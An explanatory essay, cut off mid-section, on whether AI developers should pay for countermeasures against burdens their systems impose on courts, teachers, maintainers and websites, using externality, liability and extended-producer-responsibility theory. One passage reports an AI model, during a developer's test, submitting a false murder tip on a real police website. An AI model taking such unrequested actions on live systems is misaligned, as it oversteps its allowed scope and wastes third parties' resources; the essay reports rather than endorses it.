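# Should AI developers have to fund countermeasures for the people their deployments burden?

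## Burdens, countermeasures and the duties in question

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and software code on request, at very little cost per item. Much of this output ends up with people who never asked for it but have to deal with it. Teachers marking essays, court clerks handling briefs, editors reading submissions and security teams investigating reported flaws all spend time finding out whether an item is genuine, accurate or worth answering. The companies that build the systems do not pay for that time, and usually neither do the senders. One proposed remedy is to require the companies to supply tools that make the checking easier, or to pay for the work.

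### The parties

The developer is the company that builds an AI model or system and releases it. European and Californian law call it the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions for the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, for payment or free of charge. A company that sells a chatbot under its own brand is therefore a provider, even if it commissioned another firm to build it.

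A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product, such as a law firm that drafts with a chatbot. The AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use from this category, so a student who has a chatbot write an essay is only a user. The Act's duties for deployers therefore do not cover private users, who send a good deal of the material that others must check.

The burdened party is the person or institution that must spend time or money because others use an AI system. *AI Debt* (2026) describes the relation as a loan in which whoever sends out AI-written work without checking it runs up the debt, and somebody else often repays it. The paper counts judges, teachers and reviewers among the people who bear this burden, along with managers and colleagues. Managers and colleagues are a different case because they share an employer with the person who used the tool.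 When a manager corrects a subordinate's AI-written memo, the firm that allowed the tool can weigh the hours lost against the hours saved and change its policy, but a court cannot do the same with the people who file papers in it.

One institution can hold several roles. A university that licenses a chatbot for its staff is a deployer, but it is also a burdened party when it has to mark essays that its students wrote with another chatbot.

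### What counts as a deployment burden

A deployment burden is the extra cost of checking, sorting or repairing that a released AI system causes for people outside the transaction between the developer and its customer. It is a kind of externality, which economists define as a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 gave the example of factory smoke, which imposes a cost on neighbours that the factory leaves out of its prices.

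The word "extra" means that only increases count, since teachers looked for plagiarism and clerks looked up citations long before chatbots. The definition also leaves out benefits, though externalities can be positive. For example, a software project that receives many worthless flaw reports may also receive some valuable ones. Whether to subtract such benefits is a question for the argument about who should pay.

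Several other complaints about AI fall outside the definition. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice is the product's own user and can appeal to the terms of service and consumer law. An author who objects to the use of a book as training data would have the same grievance even if the model were never deployed. Training and deployment can both burden the same institution, though. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) lists two problems for free archives and encyclopedias: higher bandwidth bills from the programs that collect training data, and more work on moderation and quality control. Only the second is a deployment burden in the sense used here.

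Job losses are harder to classify, since Faivre and Cen discuss them as an externality of AI too. But an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has nothing to check, sort or repair, and a detector would not bring the commissions back. The remedies Faivre and Cen consider for displaced workers, such as retraining, have little in common with those a court or an editor needs.

### Why checking costs more than making

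In a hypothetical example, an office receives 2,000 documents a year and spends half an hour checking each, or 1,000 hours in total. Then an AI system that can write such a document in a minute becomes available, and the office receives 6,000 a year, which take 3,000 hours to check. The people who sent the additional 4,000 documents spent about 67 hours generating them, while the office spends an additional 2,000 hours checking them.

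In general, if N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of documents before and after, and t₀ and t₁ the hours needed to check one, the burden is

N₁ × t₁ − N₀ × t₀.

Both terms can change. Suppose AI-written documents contain invented references, so staff must look up every reference and checking a document takes 40 minutes instead of 30. The total rises to 4,000 hours and the burden to 3,000.

Half an hour is a reasonable assumption. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that every security report to curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or between one and a half and twelve working hours in total. The jump in volume is also realistic. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), some projects that used to get two or three reports a week now get hundreds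 at once.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, explains why institutions were so exposed to this. Writing a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept out many people with nothing to report. Peer review relied on that filter, though nobody had designed it. AI removes most of the effort of writing but much less of the effort of checking. The author writes a paper only once, while every reader who wants to rely on it has to check it again. On Ma's account, the system works only as long as the effort of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what the community can manage.

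Past that point, institutions start restricting what they accept. Ma cites a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before review, that in October 2025 stopped taking computer science survey articles unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. A rule like that saves the server's moderators time but burdens honest authors, and a count of checking hours doesn't include that burden.

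Ma doubts that better AI could solve the problem by doing the checking too. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems however good the best ones become, and they profit as long as plausible work gets through. This argument is strong and applies well beyond science. Ma also argues that progress in generation multiplies output immediately, while progress in verification has to be applied item by item. How well this second argument holds depends on the kind of check. Ma is concerned with checking whether a scientific argument is valid, which requires following a long chain of reasoning. By contrast, software can look up whether a cited court case exists, and can do ten thousand such lookups about as easily as ten.

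Even a good tool reduces only the time needed to check each item, not the number of items that arrive. If software halves the checking time in the illustrative office, the 3,000 hours fall to 1,500, which is still 50% more than before AI. If the intake then doubles, the total returns to 3,000 hours.

The senders could check their own documents first, but they have little incentive to. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models deployers who each choose how much to verify. A deployer bears the full cost of its own checking but gets only a small share of the benefit, because the resulting precedents and tools help everyone. When deployers also escape part of the liability for their errors, they check less than is best for society, and in the limiting case they do not check at all.

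### Detection, verification and remediation

A countermeasure is anything that lowers a deployment burden, such as a tool, a service, staff time, or advance notice to security teams that a model good at finding software flaws is about to come out. What it has to do depends on the burdened party's problem, and people tend to use the word "checking" for three different tasks.

Detection establishes whether an AI system produced or altered a piece of content. For example, a picture editor uploads a photograph to a developer's website, which checks it for a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that the developer's image generator leaves in its output.

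Verification establishes whether content is true or authentic, whoever or whatever produced it. For example, a court clerk verifies a citation in a brief by searching a legal database for the case.

Remediation repairs the damage or the weakness, as when a program's maintainer writes and ships a patch for a security flaw.

The clerk needs to know whether a cited case exists and supports the point. An AI-text detector is of little use for this, because a lawyer who drafted with AI may have confirmed every citation, and one who didn't may have got a case wrong. The teacher could use software to confirm that every statement in an essay is correct and still not know whether the student had learned anything by writing it. For the maintainer, successful verification can even add work, because somebody has to fix a reported flaw once a tool has confirmed that it is real.

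Official names can blur the difference between detection and verification. California's law on AI-generated media first required an "AI detection tool". An amendment of September 2026 replaced it with a "disclosure verification tool", as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. In the terms used here, the new tool is still a detection tool, because it tells people whether the provider's own system made or altered a file, not whether what the file shows happened.

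### What a developer might owe

The mildest duty is disclosure. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission (2026) explained in its July guidelines that providers must give this information by the first interaction, and that a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. The notice helps the person in the conversation, but if a student copies a chatbot's answer into an essay, the essay's reader won't see the notice. Disclosure helps outsiders more when an AI agent writes to them directly, since one way to comply is to put a label at the top of the agent's email. The illustrative office could then sort its post faster, though checking each document it selected would still take half an hour.

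A duty to supply goes further by requiring the developer to provide a working tool or service. The developer pays to build and run it, but the office's staff still operate it and decide what to do with the result. If the tool halves the checking time, the office still has 1,500 of the 3,000 hours of work. If the tool does detection but the office needed verification, nearly all 3,000 hours remain.

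Under a duty to fund, the developer pays for countermeasures that others choose or run. The office could use the money to hire another clerk or buy a tool from the developer's competitor. This fits the need better than a tool the developer chooses, but unlike a duty to supply, it requires somebody to set the amount, divide it among the developers and decide which offices get how much.

The most demanding duty is to compensate, which means paying for losses that have already occurred. Under this duty, the office would bill developers for its 2,000 extra hours. It would have to show that AI caused them and, unless developers paid as a group, whose AI it was. This is difficult when the documents carry no mark.

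This order reflects how much of the burden each duty can move onto the developer, not how much each duty costs. A detector that serves hundreds of millions of people could cost more than a modest payment into a fund for courts.

A general tax on AI companies differs from a duty to fund countermeasures. Faivre and Cen use the OECD's definition of taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments" to government, where "unrequited" means the payer gets nothing particular in return. They point out that the revenue does not automatically reach the people who bear the harm; a legislature has to reserve it for them. A corrective tax of the kind Pigou proposed can work even if the government spends the proceeds on roads, because it raises the price of the harmful activity and so reduces its volume. The office might then receive fewer documents but get no help checking those that still arrive. A levy reserved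 by law for countermeasures is very close to a duty to fund them, and the main difference is who collects the money.

Liability in court applies after the event and requires a claimant to prove a case against a particular defendant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* groups strict liability with compulsory insurance and content-marking rules because all of them make deployers bear risks they would otherwise pass on. This is reasonable as an account of incentives, but it overlooks a large difference for the burdened party: an editor can scan for the marks that a marking rule requires, but has to sue to benefit from a liability rule. A duty to supply countermeasures can exist without any right to sue. Under the Californian act, which took effect in August 2026, public authorities can seek penalties of $5,000 per violation per day, but private parties have no claim, according to Morgan Lewis's briefing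 *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). A duty to compensate need not go through the courts either, if a public scheme pays claims at fixed rates.

California and the EU already address free tools for detecting AI-generated content. California requires every provider of a publicly accessible generative system to offer one for images, video and audio, according to the amended text reproduced by CalMatters (2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice on how to comply agree to offer detection free of charge in most cases, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The remaining question is how far the duty should extend. Essays, briefs and flaw reports are mostly text, which the tools required by California need not cover, and neither set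 of rules requires developers to verify citations, repair flaws or pay for anyone's time.

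## The argument that developers should pay, premise by premise

The case for making developers do more than offer free detectors rests on four premises:

1. The release of an AI system causes a deployment burden.
2. The people who carry the burden did not agree to it, and nobody compensates them.
3. The developer profits from the release, or can reduce the burden more cheaply than anyone else.
4. Whoever causes an uncompensated burden for people who did not agree to it, and either profits from it or can reduce it most cheaply, should bear its cost.

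If all four premises hold, the developer should pay. The first three are factual claims, which may be true of one burden and false of another. The fourth is a principle, which people can reject even if they accept the other three.

The argument is modelled on Pigou's example of a smoking factory. The factory makes the smoke, the neighbours never agreed to breathe it, and the owner both earns the profit and controls the chimney. Most economists who followed Pigou concluded that the owner should be liable for the damage, a view that Coase (1960) described and then attacked in *The Problem of Social Cost*. Generative AI rarely fits this model so neatly. When a student hands in a chatbot's essay, the student chose to do it, the developer supplied the tool, and the university may be the party that can most easily solve the problem, by setting a different assignment.

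### Who causes the burden

The closest parallel to factory smoke is the load that crawlers put on other people's websites. AI companies use these programs, which fetch web pages automatically, to collect training data and to supply AI search products with fresh pages. In *Creepy crawlies*, Ryabitsev (2026) measured the effect on git.kernel.org, the site that publishes the Linux kernel's source code. The site receives about six million requests a day for individual code changes, and Ryabitsev estimates that only 2% of its traffic is legitimate. Of its 90 processor cores, 14 to 16 do nothing but turn code changes into web pages for crawlers, which is more work than the site does for all its legitimate users. Hardly any of this work is necessary, because anyone can copy the project's whole history with one command. The crawlers instead request the same 1.48 million changes page by page, and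 then again from each of some 900 near-identical copies.

Libraries and archives report the same trouble. Weinberg, in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, surveyed 43 institutions in early 2025. Traffic had risen at 39 of them, and 27 blamed bots collecting AI training data. Shearer and Walk (2025), in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, asked similar questions of the archives where universities post their research. According to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, more than 90% of the 66 that answered had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week. Maimann (2026), in *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots*, described academic sites still slowing down or crashing in November 2026.

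A company whose crawler overloads a server does so directly, without any user's decision in between, but it can be hard to find out which company it is. Ryabitsev could at first block crawlers by name, because they identified themselves. Now the requests come through millions of home and mobile connections, including people's televisions, and each address makes four or five requests and never returns. The owner of a database of charitable donors, however, was able to trace 117,000 page views a day to Amazon's AI search crawler (PatronView, *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots*, 2026). Site owners who have to guess may bill the wrong party. Stroshane (2026), in *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs*, warned librarians about bots that search catalogues for hundreds of authors' names in quick succession, and illustrated the warning with a page from a campaign that hunts for "pornographic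 books" in school libraries. An AI developer probably isn't responsible for those searches.

The definition of a deployment burden excludes crawling for training data but covers Amazon's search crawler, because that crawler serves a product people are using.

In the second test case, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. No customer was involved, and nobody at Anthropic had asked for a tip. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then searched their records and found that it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

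Anthropic might say that it neither intended nor expected the tip, but that would bear on how much it is to blame and hardly on whether it caused the tip, since it chose the model, the task and the live websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website, when the model should not have, among the behaviours it covers, and calls the real-world impact of the cases minimal. The burden in this episode was one spam entry and a search of the records, so it matters here mainly as a clear example of a developer causing a burden with no user involved.

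The causal claim is much weaker in the student's case. Chatbots can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment within seconds (Digital Journal, *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, 2026), but a student still has to decide to hand one in. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally ends the first person's causal responsibility for what follows. On their view, the student causes the teacher's extra work, and the developer only provides an opportunity.

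That seems right about any one essay. But a deployment burden is a difference between two totals, and individual choices do not explain why the total changed. The illustrative office's intake tripled because writing a document came to take only a minute, not because the senders all changed character in the same year. Lawmakers reason this way about many products. Each drinker chooses to drink, for example, but the price and availability of alcohol affect how many accidents there are.

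This reply shows that AI developers together cause the increase, but not that any one of them does. If a single company withdrew its chatbot, most students would switch to a competitor's and the amount of marking would stay the same. Applied strictly, this reasoning would also excuse each of ten factories on a river when the waste from any nine would have killed the fish, so it excuses too much. Still, it is a reason to prefer a common fund, paid for by developers as a group, to compensation claims against individual developers.

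Causation is therefore clearest in the two cases where a developer's own operations created the work. But most of the extra essays, briefs and submissions, like the student's essay, reach their readers because someone chose to send them.

### Coase's objection

Coase's objection would apply even to the factory. He held that harm of this kind is reciprocal. Smoke harms the neighbours, but stopping it harms the factory and its customers, and there would be no harm if nobody lived next door. "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A," he wrote, in a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023). Coase thought the sensible question was which harm is more serious.

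One of his examples was an 1879 English case about a confectioner whose machinery had run for years without complaint. Then the doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen wall, and the noise became a nuisance. Both the machinery and the new room were necessary for the dispute. Similarly, chatbots burden a university partly because it awards marks for essays that students write at home. An oral examination would avoid the problem, though it would take more staff time and suit some subjects badly.

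Coase is best known for concluding from this that, if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree on the cheapest arrangement whoever held the legal right. The side with more to gain could pay the other. But bargaining is usually expensive, as Coase knew. The office can't negotiate with thousands of strangers, and Ryabitsev doesn't even know who is on the other side. Some of Coase's readers still conclude that the law can leave such disputes alone. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* points out that economists embraced the first four sections of his article, which fill seven and a half of its 44 pages, and paid less attention to the rest, where transaction costs explain the courts' decisions.

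So Coase's argument removes the presumption that whoever causes a cost must pay for it, but it doesn't rule out a duty on developers. Anyone who accepts the argument has to compare the possible arrangements, including ones in which the burdened institution changes its own practice.

### Consent and compensation

It is not obvious that librarians never agreed to any of this. The Scholarly Kitchen guest post *Have You Proved You're Human Today?* (2025) explains that libraries historically encouraged bots to harvest their collections and wrote structured descriptions to help them, because they wanted people to find the material. That work now makes libraries an especially attractive target. Police tip forms are also open to anyone, and journals ask for submissions.

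But invitations come with expectations. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, describe the old bargain of the open web, in which publishers let platforms use their content in return for acknowledgement and visitors. At PatronView, Anthropic's crawlers made 35,000 page requests for each visitor they sent back, far more than the roughly 3,000 that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, gives for the same crawlers. Macpherson and Tumadóttir also cite a report that 30% of web scrapes violate robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what automated visitors may fetch. Those owners clearly did not consent. Whether the others consented depends on what one thinks the invitation covered, and an invitation to index a page for a search engine does not obviously cover copying it nine hundred times.

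An institution that doesn't withdraw its invitation has not necessarily accepted the burden. For a library, withdrawing it would mean giving up part of its purpose. According to the author copy published by the GLAM-E Lab, respondents to Weinberg's survey were reluctant to put their collections behind logins because logins would also hinder welcome visitors and conflict with the aim of making collections easy to reach. A court has even less choice, since it cannot turn away people who want to file a claim.

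Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, prefers contracts to lawsuits for sharing the risks of AI. He imagines AI systems negotiating a contract for each commercial use, with terms that depend on the risk and may include payments to injured bystanders. In return, developers would be shielded from tort claims (lawsuits for harm). A reader commented on the essay that the central question is what happens when a negligent developer injures a third party with whom it has no contract. The same objection applies to deployment burdens, because teachers and court clerks are not party to the agreement between a chatbot company and its customer. That agreement will protect them only if the companies choose to include such a clause or a legislature requires it.

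The other half of the premise is that nobody compensates the burdened. Defenders of the developers can answer that the same institutions also gain from AI. Carnegie Mellon University's library, for example, has built an AI agent, ScottAI, that answers readers' questions (CMU Libraries, *Beyond the Chatbot*, 2026). Universities use chatbots in research and administration, and a software maintainer who complains about worthless flaw reports may write code with the same model that produced them.

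Whether such gains count as compensation depends on how they arise. A neighbour who buys the factory's goods at the ordinary price has not been compensated for the smoke. The library likewise has to spend at least staff time to get its benefits, and some of that time goes on new checking. In February 2026, for example, ScottAI relied on an article from 2019 to tell a reader, wrongly, that the library had an audiobook streaming service, and it repeated the error when the reader questioned it. But a fair account of the burden should deduct gains that arrive along with it, such as the few valuable flaw reports that a software project receives among many worthless ones, because the project neither asked nor paid for them. Even then, the person who sorts the reports may not be the one who benefits, because the software's users get most of the added security.

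### Profit and the cheapest precaution

The premise about the developer's position joins two reasons for charging someone, and they need separate tests.

Profit is the weaker ground. Developers do earn money from released systems, but they may lose money on every student who uses a free chatbot and earn nothing directly from a model they give away. Senders benefit too, so if profit or advantage makes a party responsible, a lawyer who saves a day's drafting has at least as much reason to pay as the company that charged a few dollars for the help. A charge on the developer could reach the lawyer indirectly through a higher subscription price, which is roughly what Pigou wanted, but it would also reach subscribers who never send anyone anything.

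The legal scholar Guido Calabresi turned the second reason into a rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that could avoid it most cheaply, regardless of fault, to give that party a reason to avoid it.

Suppose that 500 offices like the one in the earlier example each spend 1,000 hours a year looking up references because chatbots invent some of them. At $30 an hour, this costs $15 million a year. If developers could prevent invented references for $5 million a year, Calabresi's rule would put the cost on them, and society would save $10 million. Now suppose a software firm sells each office a tool that does the lookups for $6,000 a year, or $3 million in total. The offices are then the cheapest avoiders. They already bear the cost, so they have reason to buy the tool, and making developers pay would not reduce the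 waste further. One could still think it fair for developers to pay, but the fair amount would then surely be the $3 million for the tools, not the $15 million the offices would lose without them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied the same test to AI companies when it responded to a US Senate bill. The bill would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The institute argues that a brokerage has a compliance department and knows what it is doing with the model, and that even a private investor can buy legal advice on one planned transaction for less than a developer would spend guarding against every possible violation. It also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks full liability for all outputs would probably bankrupt AI providers. On this view, the user is responsible,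 and suing the developer only targets the party with the most money.

This is a persuasive argument against open-ended liability for users' offences, but it applies less well to countermeasures. The Cato Institute's reasoning depends on the many different things users might do wrong, whereas a developer builds a watermark or a check for invented references only once. The reasoning also assumes that the user stands to lose from the violation, as a brokerage that could lose its licence does. Someone who sends 50 generated flaw reports in the hope of a reward could easily avoid burdening others but won't, because they have little to lose if 49 are worthless.

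Splitting responsibility between developers and deployers may work better than assigning all of it to one of them. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing liability between the two according to the source of the harm. It notes that drafts of the EU's AI Act similarly gave each obligation to the actor best placed to deal with the risk. Providers would manage risks that arise in development, and users would have to follow the instructions. For example, if a law firm files a brief containing a reference that a model invented, the developer can make such inventions less frequent but has no control over whether the firm looks up the reference before filing.

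### Developers as gatekeepers

Someone who accepts that the user is the wrongdoer can still want the developer to act. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on parties who do not mainly commit or benefit from misconduct but might be able to prevent it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He set four conditions: ordinary penalties cannot deter the wrongdoers; the gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to step in; the gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have; and the law can get the gatekeeper to do so at a reasonable cost.

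Student cheating meets some of these conditions. Penalties don't deter students well when teachers cannot prove who wrote an essay, and a chatbot company has no strong commercial reason to expose its subscribers. But a student who knows that one company marks its text can avoid that gatekeeper by using another company's chatbot or an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

Unlike someone who uses AI to deceive, a lawyer who files an invented citation doesn't want it to be false. The lawyer has no reason to switch to a worse chatbot to avoid a check that would catch the error. Kraakman's reliability condition is therefore much easier to meet when the burden comes from carelessness than when it comes from deceit, and developers can do more about carelessness.

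Gatekeeping can give private firms too much power over others. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo studied firms that regulators enlist to police other businesses by inspecting them and punishing violations. He thinks this could help regulators with few resources, but warns that a bad design creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority." A developer that had to stop academic cheating might start reading students' conversations and reporting them to universities. Offering universities a tool would give the developer much less power, which is a reason to prefer a duty to supply or fund countermeasures over a duty to police.

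### A model of who should bear the cost of AI errors

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares liability for developers with liability for operators, the professionals who use the AI. In its mathematical model, an operator can play safe and earn nothing, or go ahead with a risky project that earns V. With probability q, circumstances are bad and the project does harm H, which is larger than V, to third parties. The operator then also loses d in reputation.

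Before deciding, the operator can buy advice from an AI system. With probability p the advice rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. The advice is therefore right with probability

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

The operator can pay k to check the advice, and a check exposes unsound advice with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise p above a baseline p₀ that is freely available to everyone. Customers cannot see whether the developer has done so.

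If the operator is liable, it weighs the full harm, so it makes the best choices for society about when to check the advice and when to go ahead. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't observe and the developer owes nothing when the advice is wrong.

A liable developer invests in accuracy until a further gain would cost as much as it saves in damages. Each unit of p saves qH/2 when the operator doesn't check and (1 − m)qH/2 when the operator does, because checks stop some errors before they cause harm. The operator may check too little, since the developer pays for the harm if the AI's advice is wrong. De Chiara and colleagues also find that in some cases an operator with a reputation to protect checks too much or becomes too cautious to use the AI.

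Their numerical example sets V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. By their formulas, a liable operator ignores the AI when p is below about 0.14, uses and checks it between 0.14 and 0.89, and uses it without checking above that. With the cost of accuracy they assume, operator liability gives the better overall result when the baseline p₀ is between 0.14 and roughly 0.65. Above that range developer liability is better, even though a liable operator would keep checking until p reaches 0.89. In general, operator liability can be better only where it leads to worthwhile checking, and developer liability is better once the technology is accurate enough. With no liability, the operator is as careless as under developer liability and the developer invests as little as under operator liability.

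This is evidence against the view that users alone should always answer for AI errors, and the evidence gets stronger as models improve. Three details of the analysis matter for countermeasures:

- If customers could observe accuracy, operator liability would by itself produce the best outcome. Publishing reliable error rates might therefore achieve some of what a payment duty is meant to achieve.
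- Better checking can weaken the developer's effort. With m = 0.8, each gain in accuracy saves a liable developer only a fifth of what it would save without checks. A good verification tool could have the same effect.
- De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that manufacturers may have to cover whatever harm their users cannot afford to pay for. Students and people who represent themselves in court are often in that position.

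The model represents burdened third parties only as the sum H, and they make no decisions in it. It therefore cannot show whether a court or a university should adapt, which is the possibility Coase insisted on considering.

### Causing, benefiting and being able to help

The principle that turns these facts into a duty draws on three grounds for charging someone. The test cases show how often they disagree.

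| Burden | Who causes it | Who benefits | Who can reduce it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler load | The company running the crawler | The same company | The same company, by copying data in bulk |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic, by keeping such tests off live websites |
| Generated essay | The student; developers together raise the number | The student and the developer | The university or the developer, depending on the course |

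A developer can have a duty to pay without having benefited. Anthropic gained nothing from the false police tip, yet it would be odd to say that the police should bear the cost of tracing it. Benefiting is also not enough to create a duty. The firms that sell chips and electricity to AI companies profit from every generated essay, but few people would say they should cover the teacher's costs. Philosophers who defend a "beneficiary pays" principle, such as Daniel Butt and Edward Page, mostly apply it where the wrongdoers are dead or cannot pay, as with historical injustice and past emissions. AI developers still exist and can be found, so there is less need for someone to pay in their place.

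Ability alone, by contrast, would impose the duty on too many companies. A search company with excellent engineers might build the best citation checker in the world, but if it had never released a chatbot, requiring it to give the checker away would penalize it for being competent. A developer's ability is relevant because the developer helped cause the problem. Causation is therefore needed to identify who may fairly be given the duty, while ability is the better guide to what they should have to do.

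The polluter-pays principle combines the two similarly. When the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies, adopted it in 1972, it recommended that polluters bear the cost of the prevention and control measures that public authorities decide on. The prices of goods would then reflect those costs, whether the pollution came from making the goods or using them. Two features of the principle carry over to AI. Producers are not excused because their customers do the polluting, and the original principle covered the cost of preventive measures, not compensation for all the remaining damage. By analogy, developers would pay for the watermark or citation checker that a regulator had chosen, but would not automatically have to compensate the office for its 2,000 hours. Extended producer responsibility later applied a similar idea to waste.

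Opponents can reply that makers of general-purpose tools have not usually had such duties. Photocopiers made plagiarism and forgery easier, and nobody required their makers to supply teachers with detectors. In 1984, the US Supreme Court ruled on a suit that film studios had brought against Sony over its video recorders. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringements if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses, as a chatbot certainly is.

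Since the 1980s Germany has charged photocopier makers a levy that goes to authors, without treating the machines as wrongful or asking which customers copied what. The levy shows that makers of lawful general-purpose tools can be charged in this way, though it replaces authors' lost income and does not pay anybody to check documents. A photocopier also needs an original and a person to operate it, while a language model supplies the content itself and an agent can then send it. The comparison with photocopiers therefore gives developers a good defence against blame for each misuse, but a much weaker one against sharing a measurable cost.

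A last objection draws on *The Theory of Environmental Policy*, in which William Baumol and Wallace Oates argued that the revenue from an efficient tax on polluters should not go to victims in proportion to the harm they suffer, because fully compensated victims have no reason to protect themselves. For example, a university that could bill developers for every hour spent on suspicious essays might never change the essays it sets.

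Burdened institutions do adapt when nobody pays them, but not always well. Ryabitsev put software in front of git.kernel.org that makes each visitor's computer solve a small mathematical puzzle. The crawlers stopped for a few months, then returned able to solve it. He made the puzzle hard enough that a phone took several seconds to solve it and became uncomfortably warm, but a few months later the crawlers could solve that too. About a third of the requests now get through, and the site is switching off features for anonymous visitors. The incentive to adapt worked as the theory predicts, but much of the burden fell on the site's legitimate users.

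How much a payment weakens the incentive depends on its form. If developers reimburse each hour of checking, an institution that finds a quicker method loses income. If they pay a fixed grant or a one-time sum for a tool, the institution benefits from any time it saves. The objection is therefore much stronger against open-ended compensation than against a duty to supply tools or pay fixed sums into a fund.

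## Extended producer responsibility

Extended producer responsibility (EPR) makes producers pay costs that arise after they sell their products. It entered EU waste law with packaging in 1994 and now covers goods from batteries to textiles. The rationale is that the company designing a package largely decides how hard it will be to recycle, but the local council has to deal with the waste.

EPRS's *Extended producer responsibility* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, adds an argument about fair competition. When the public pays to get rid of a product, its maker may be receiving an indirect subsidy. A chatbot that invents references could benefit in a similar way if court staff catch its errors at public expense, which would give it an advantage over a legal research service that checks its references before delivering them.

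### Types of responsibility

Thomas Lindhqvist introduced the concept of extended producer responsibility in a 1990 report to the Swedish environment ministry. Later reports for the ministry defined it as a strategy for reducing a product's total environmental impact by making the manufacturer responsible for its entire life cycle, "especially for the take-back, recycling and final disposal of the product" (quoted in ILSR's *The Concepts of Extended Producer Responsibility and Product Stewardship*).

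The Swedish reports also separated several kinds of responsibility. Liability covers proven environmental damage that the product causes. Financial responsibility means paying some or all of the cost of collecting, recycling or disposing of the product. Physical responsibility means handling the used product directly, as when a battery maker runs its own collection points. Informational responsibility means telling others what they need to know about the product, such as which parts of a television contain mercury.

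These types of responsibility correspond fairly well to the duties an AI developer might have. Liability resembles a duty to compensate, and financial responsibility resembles a duty to fund. Running a free detector is close to physical responsibility, because the developer does part of the checking itself. Notifying users that they are talking to an AI is informational responsibility.

Producers can carry these responsibilities individually or collectively. In an individual scheme, each company takes back its own brand or pays what its own products cost to treat. In a collective scheme, companies share the total cost, usually in proportion to their sales. This is simpler because nobody has to sort old televisions by maker, but it weakens the incentive to design products that are less expensive to recycle. Suppose a company with 5% of the television market changes a design and saves recyclers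 €100,000 a year. It would keep the whole saving in an individual scheme but only €5,000 in a collective one, where the other €95,000 would go to its competitors.

California's rule on detection tools is individual in this sense, since each provider's tool has to recognise only that provider's output. A fund for courts would be collective, which suits a burden nobody can trace to a single developer but would give each developer little reward for causing less of it.

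### How a packaging scheme works

Imagine a British yoghurt maker that sells ten million plastic pots a year, each weighing 10 grams. It registers with the regulator and reports that it has supplied 100 tonnes of plastic. The scheme's administrator adds up the tonnes that all producers have reported and estimates what councils spend on household plastic. If the total is 1 million tonnes and the cost is £400 million, the fee is £400 a tonne. The yoghurt maker gets a bill for £40,000, or 0.4p a pot, and the administrator passes the money on to the councils.

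In much of Europe the administrator is a producer responsibility organisation, a body that companies join to carry out their duties collectively. Some only collect fees and pay whoever handles the waste, while others hire the collectors and recyclers themselves.

The UK gave the job to a public body, PackUK. For 2026–27 it forecast disposal costs of £1.47 billion for councils and planned to recover about £1.56 billion from producers to cover those costs, administration and public information. Councils received more than £1.4 billion for the scheme's first year, according to *Final Year 1 pEPR payments issued to councils* (2026). The government's *Local authority payment values 2025 to 2026* lists payments in England, including about £6.1 million for Barnet in north London and £940,000 for Adur on the south coast.

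The government's guidance, *Extended producer responsibility for packaging local authority payments*, bases each payment on the council's "net efficient costs", which PackUK calculates with a model, rather than on the council's bills. A council therefore shouldn't receive more for wasting money, which partly answers Baumol and Oates's objection to full compensation. A fund for AI countermeasures could likewise pay a court for the time that a well-run court of its size needs to check references, whatever hours it reports. Councils also learn the amount by 1 November, five months before the financial year starts, which gives them time to hire people.

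### Whether fees change products

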